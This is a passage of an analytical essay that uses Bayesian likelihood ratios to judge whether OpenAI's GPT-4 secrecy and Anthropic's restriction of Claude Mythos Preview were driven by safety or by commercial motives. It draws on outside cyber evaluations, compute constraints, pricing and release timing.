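That is about 1 to 11, or a 9 percent chance that OpenAI would have published these details if it had feared no harm. This estimate doesn't measure whether OpenAI was sincere about safety. Sutskever had argued for secrecy on safety grounds in 2016 and may still have believed that argument in 2023. But this case is a poor example of a lab using danger as a pretext, because OpenAI named competition first.

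### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it would not offer the model to the public. In tests, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to these abilities, which could help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic also said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

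Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing and could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic set a price of $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million that it writes, but promised up to $100 million in free credits. It also gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations.

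Critics suspected that the restriction was marketing, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or that it wanted to sell a scarce product at a premium.

### Whether the danger was hype

The best outside evidence that the danger was real came from the British government. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025.

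The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and 3 successes would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. In May AISI tested a newer version, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and also finished a second simulation that no earlier model had completed, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

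Some security companies tried to match Anthropic's results with much weaker models. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had showcased, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small open-weight models. All eight models spotted Anthropic's main example, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one cost only $0.11 per million tokens. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* reports that AISLE later claimed credit for three publicly catalogued FreeBSD flaws in the same release cycle as Anthropic's three.

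AISLE sells its own AI security product, so it has an interest in the comparison. Its test also removed much of the difficulty by giving models the right piece of code, so they didn't have to search for it among millions of lines. In AISLE's defence, someone could run a cheap model on every file in turn. But after finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to take control.

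Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) treats these as separate skills. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two or three months ahead. Epoch thinks some people rated the two models as equal because they used results from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

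Epoch was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching. In curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools did. Epoch still concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

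Epoch's index includes AISI's results, so the two count as one piece of evidence. It is fairly weak evidence of motive, because a commercial company short of computing power could also have a dangerous model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the hacking skills came from general training in coding, reasoning and working independently, which are skills Anthropic sells. The table therefore gives the outside tests a ratio of only 1.5.

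Anthropic's critics have a better complaint about openness, because AI Directory reports that the company didn't fully share the results behind its warning, which made the warning hard for researchers to check. But Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* says that 99 percent of the flaws the model had found still had no fix. Publishing those flaws would have helped attackers, and withholding them did little for sales except protect the claim from scrutiny.

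### Whether Anthropic was short of computing

The evidence for the computing theory is much stronger than for the marketing one, and some of it comes from Anthropic. In a draft blog post that it accidentally made public before the launch, the company called Mythos a large model that was very expensive to run and would have to become "much more efficient before any general release", according to The Information. Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months, and its service had become less reliable as demand outgrew its servers. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the Financial Times that Anthropic may not have had enough computing power to share the model more widely.

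Lee (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that Anthropic said safety was its only motive. If Lee's paraphrase is accurate, that claim goes further than the "largely" in the system card and is somewhat hard to reconcile with the draft. The draft doesn't contradict the safety motive, because a model can be both too dangerous and too expensive to release. Anthropic also wrote the draft for publication, so it wasn't trying to keep the cost secret.

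A shortage of computing explains why Anthropic served few customers, but not why it chose these ones. A company that wanted only to ration its chips could have sold access to the highest bidders for any purpose. Anthropic picked organisations whose software many other people rely on, forbade them to use the model for other work and gave them credits. But if it could serve only about fifty customers anyway, it could still benefit commercially from famous partners and grateful governments. The credits were also a small sacrifice, worth at list prices about 0.5 percent of a year's sales at Anthropic's rate that spring.

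The shortage also weakens the cost test. Holding back a model for nine weeks would have been very expensive for a company with idle chips. Anthropic's chips were busy serving other customers, so it probably gave up much less.

### Whether Anthropic wanted to sell at a premium

The high price fits the premium theory, but little else does. Partners could use free credits first, so the restriction brought in little money while it lasted. On June 9, Anthropic released its first public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60 percent less than Mythos Preview, according to *Behold Mythos!*. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted users were paying $8 and $40 for the latest restricted model, Mythos 5.2, which was less than the public had paid for Fable 5 in June. A seller trying to profit from scarcity would probably have kept the restricted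 version expensive.

### The release in June

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards meant to stop the public from using it to hack infrastructure or get sensitive biological information, and that vetted users could use Claude Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards lifted. An Anthropic employee told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it felt more confident in its guardrails.

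Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* asks why Anthropic released Fable 5 at all if Mythos was so dangerous. Anthropic can point out that in April it had announced its plan to release a new model once safeguards were ready. According to WaveSpeedAI, the company said then that it did not intend to release Mythos Preview itself but wanted users eventually to deploy models of that class safely.

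The timing also suited Anthropic commercially. Just over a week earlier it had filed confidentially to sell shares, and a new best-selling model would help the sale. An anonymous newsletter, The Executive Brief, relays the theory that large new computing deals, not better safeguards, made the release possible. The lower price is consistent with the model having become cheaper to run, which was the condition in Anthropic's accidental draft. So the safety explanation and the computing explanation both predict a release in June.

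In November the public could buy Fable 5.2, while only vetted organisations could use Mythos 5.2. The two have different safeguards, but Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model, so the cost of running it can't explain why only Mythos 5.2 is restricted.

Concern about misuse is the most natural explanation for that, but a company that cared only about profit might do the same. It would fear lawsuits from victims of an attack, and the government had already used export controls to suspend its newest models in June. The safeguards can also protect revenue. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5's filters flag dangerous requests and also attempts to distil the model or build other frontier AI.

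| Test | What Anthropic did | Probability if safety was needed | Probability if commercial interest was enough | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Held back a model that outside tests found unusually good at hacking | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Confidence | Let AISI test it, and gave defenders access for cybersecurity only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| Cost | Gave up general sales for nine weeks while short of computing | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 |
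| Profit | Released a model with safeguards soon after filing to sell shares | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| Profit | Still kept the version with fewer safeguards for vetted users in November | 0.90 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Private statements | Wrote in a draft that the model must become cheaper to run before release | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.5 |

The odds are:

1.5 × 2 × 1 × 0.8 × 2 × 0.5 = 2.4

This gives about a 71 percent chance that Anthropic would have released Mythos Preview more widely in April if it had not feared misuse. A shortage of computing power is the main reason the figure isn't higher. Marketing and premium pricing may have made the restriction more attractive, but neither alone explains the pattern of access well.

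### How far the estimates move

For GPT-4, the most disputed ratio is probably the 0.5 for the items OpenAI hid. Someone who thinks any detail about training speeds up a dangerous race would put it closer to 1. For Mythos Preview, it is the 0.5 for the accidental draft. A defender could say the draft only described an engineering problem, and a critic could say it revealed the real reason.

| Assumption | Chance that safety was needed: GPT-4 | Chance that safety was needed: Mythos Preview |
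|---|---|---|
| As estimated above | 9 percent | 71 percent |
| Most disputed ratio halved | 4 percent | 55 percent |
| Most disputed ratio doubled | 16 percent | 83 percent |
| Starting from 20 percent, not even odds | 2 percent | 38 percent |
| Starting from 80 percent, not even odds | 27 percent | 91 percent |

Halving any one ratio halves the odds, so the second row would be the same whichever ratio a critic halved. The estimate for GPT-4 is much more robust than the one for Mythos Preview. A defender of OpenAI would have to raise the combined ratio almost elevenfold to reach even odds, while a critic of Anthropic would have to cut its ratio by a factor of only 2.4. Someone who starts with a low opinion of labs' safety claims could also see the same evidence about Mythos Preview and still reasonably think that commercial interest was a sufficient explanation.

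For GPT-4, the most useful missing evidence is what OpenAI's managers said while deciding what to leave out of the report. Suppose a record showed that they had planned to publish the computing figure and removed it after their safety staff objected. If such a record were ten times as likely when safety was needed as when it wasn't, the estimate would rise from 9 to 48 percent. Finding out whether OpenAI showed the details to third parties would change the estimate much less.

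For Mythos Preview, the missing fact is how much computing capacity Anthropic thought it had. Its capacity plan from the spring of 2026 would show whether it could have served the model to all its paying customers. If it could have, the ratio might be 3 instead of the draft's 0.5, which would raise the estimate to 94 percent. If Anthropic had already decided to hold the model back until it was cheaper to run, regardless of its hacking ability, a ratio of 0.1 would lower the estimate to 32 percent. Anthropic could probably show the plan to an outside evaluator, or even publish a summary, without helping a rival much, because the plan describes chips and customer demand from months ago.
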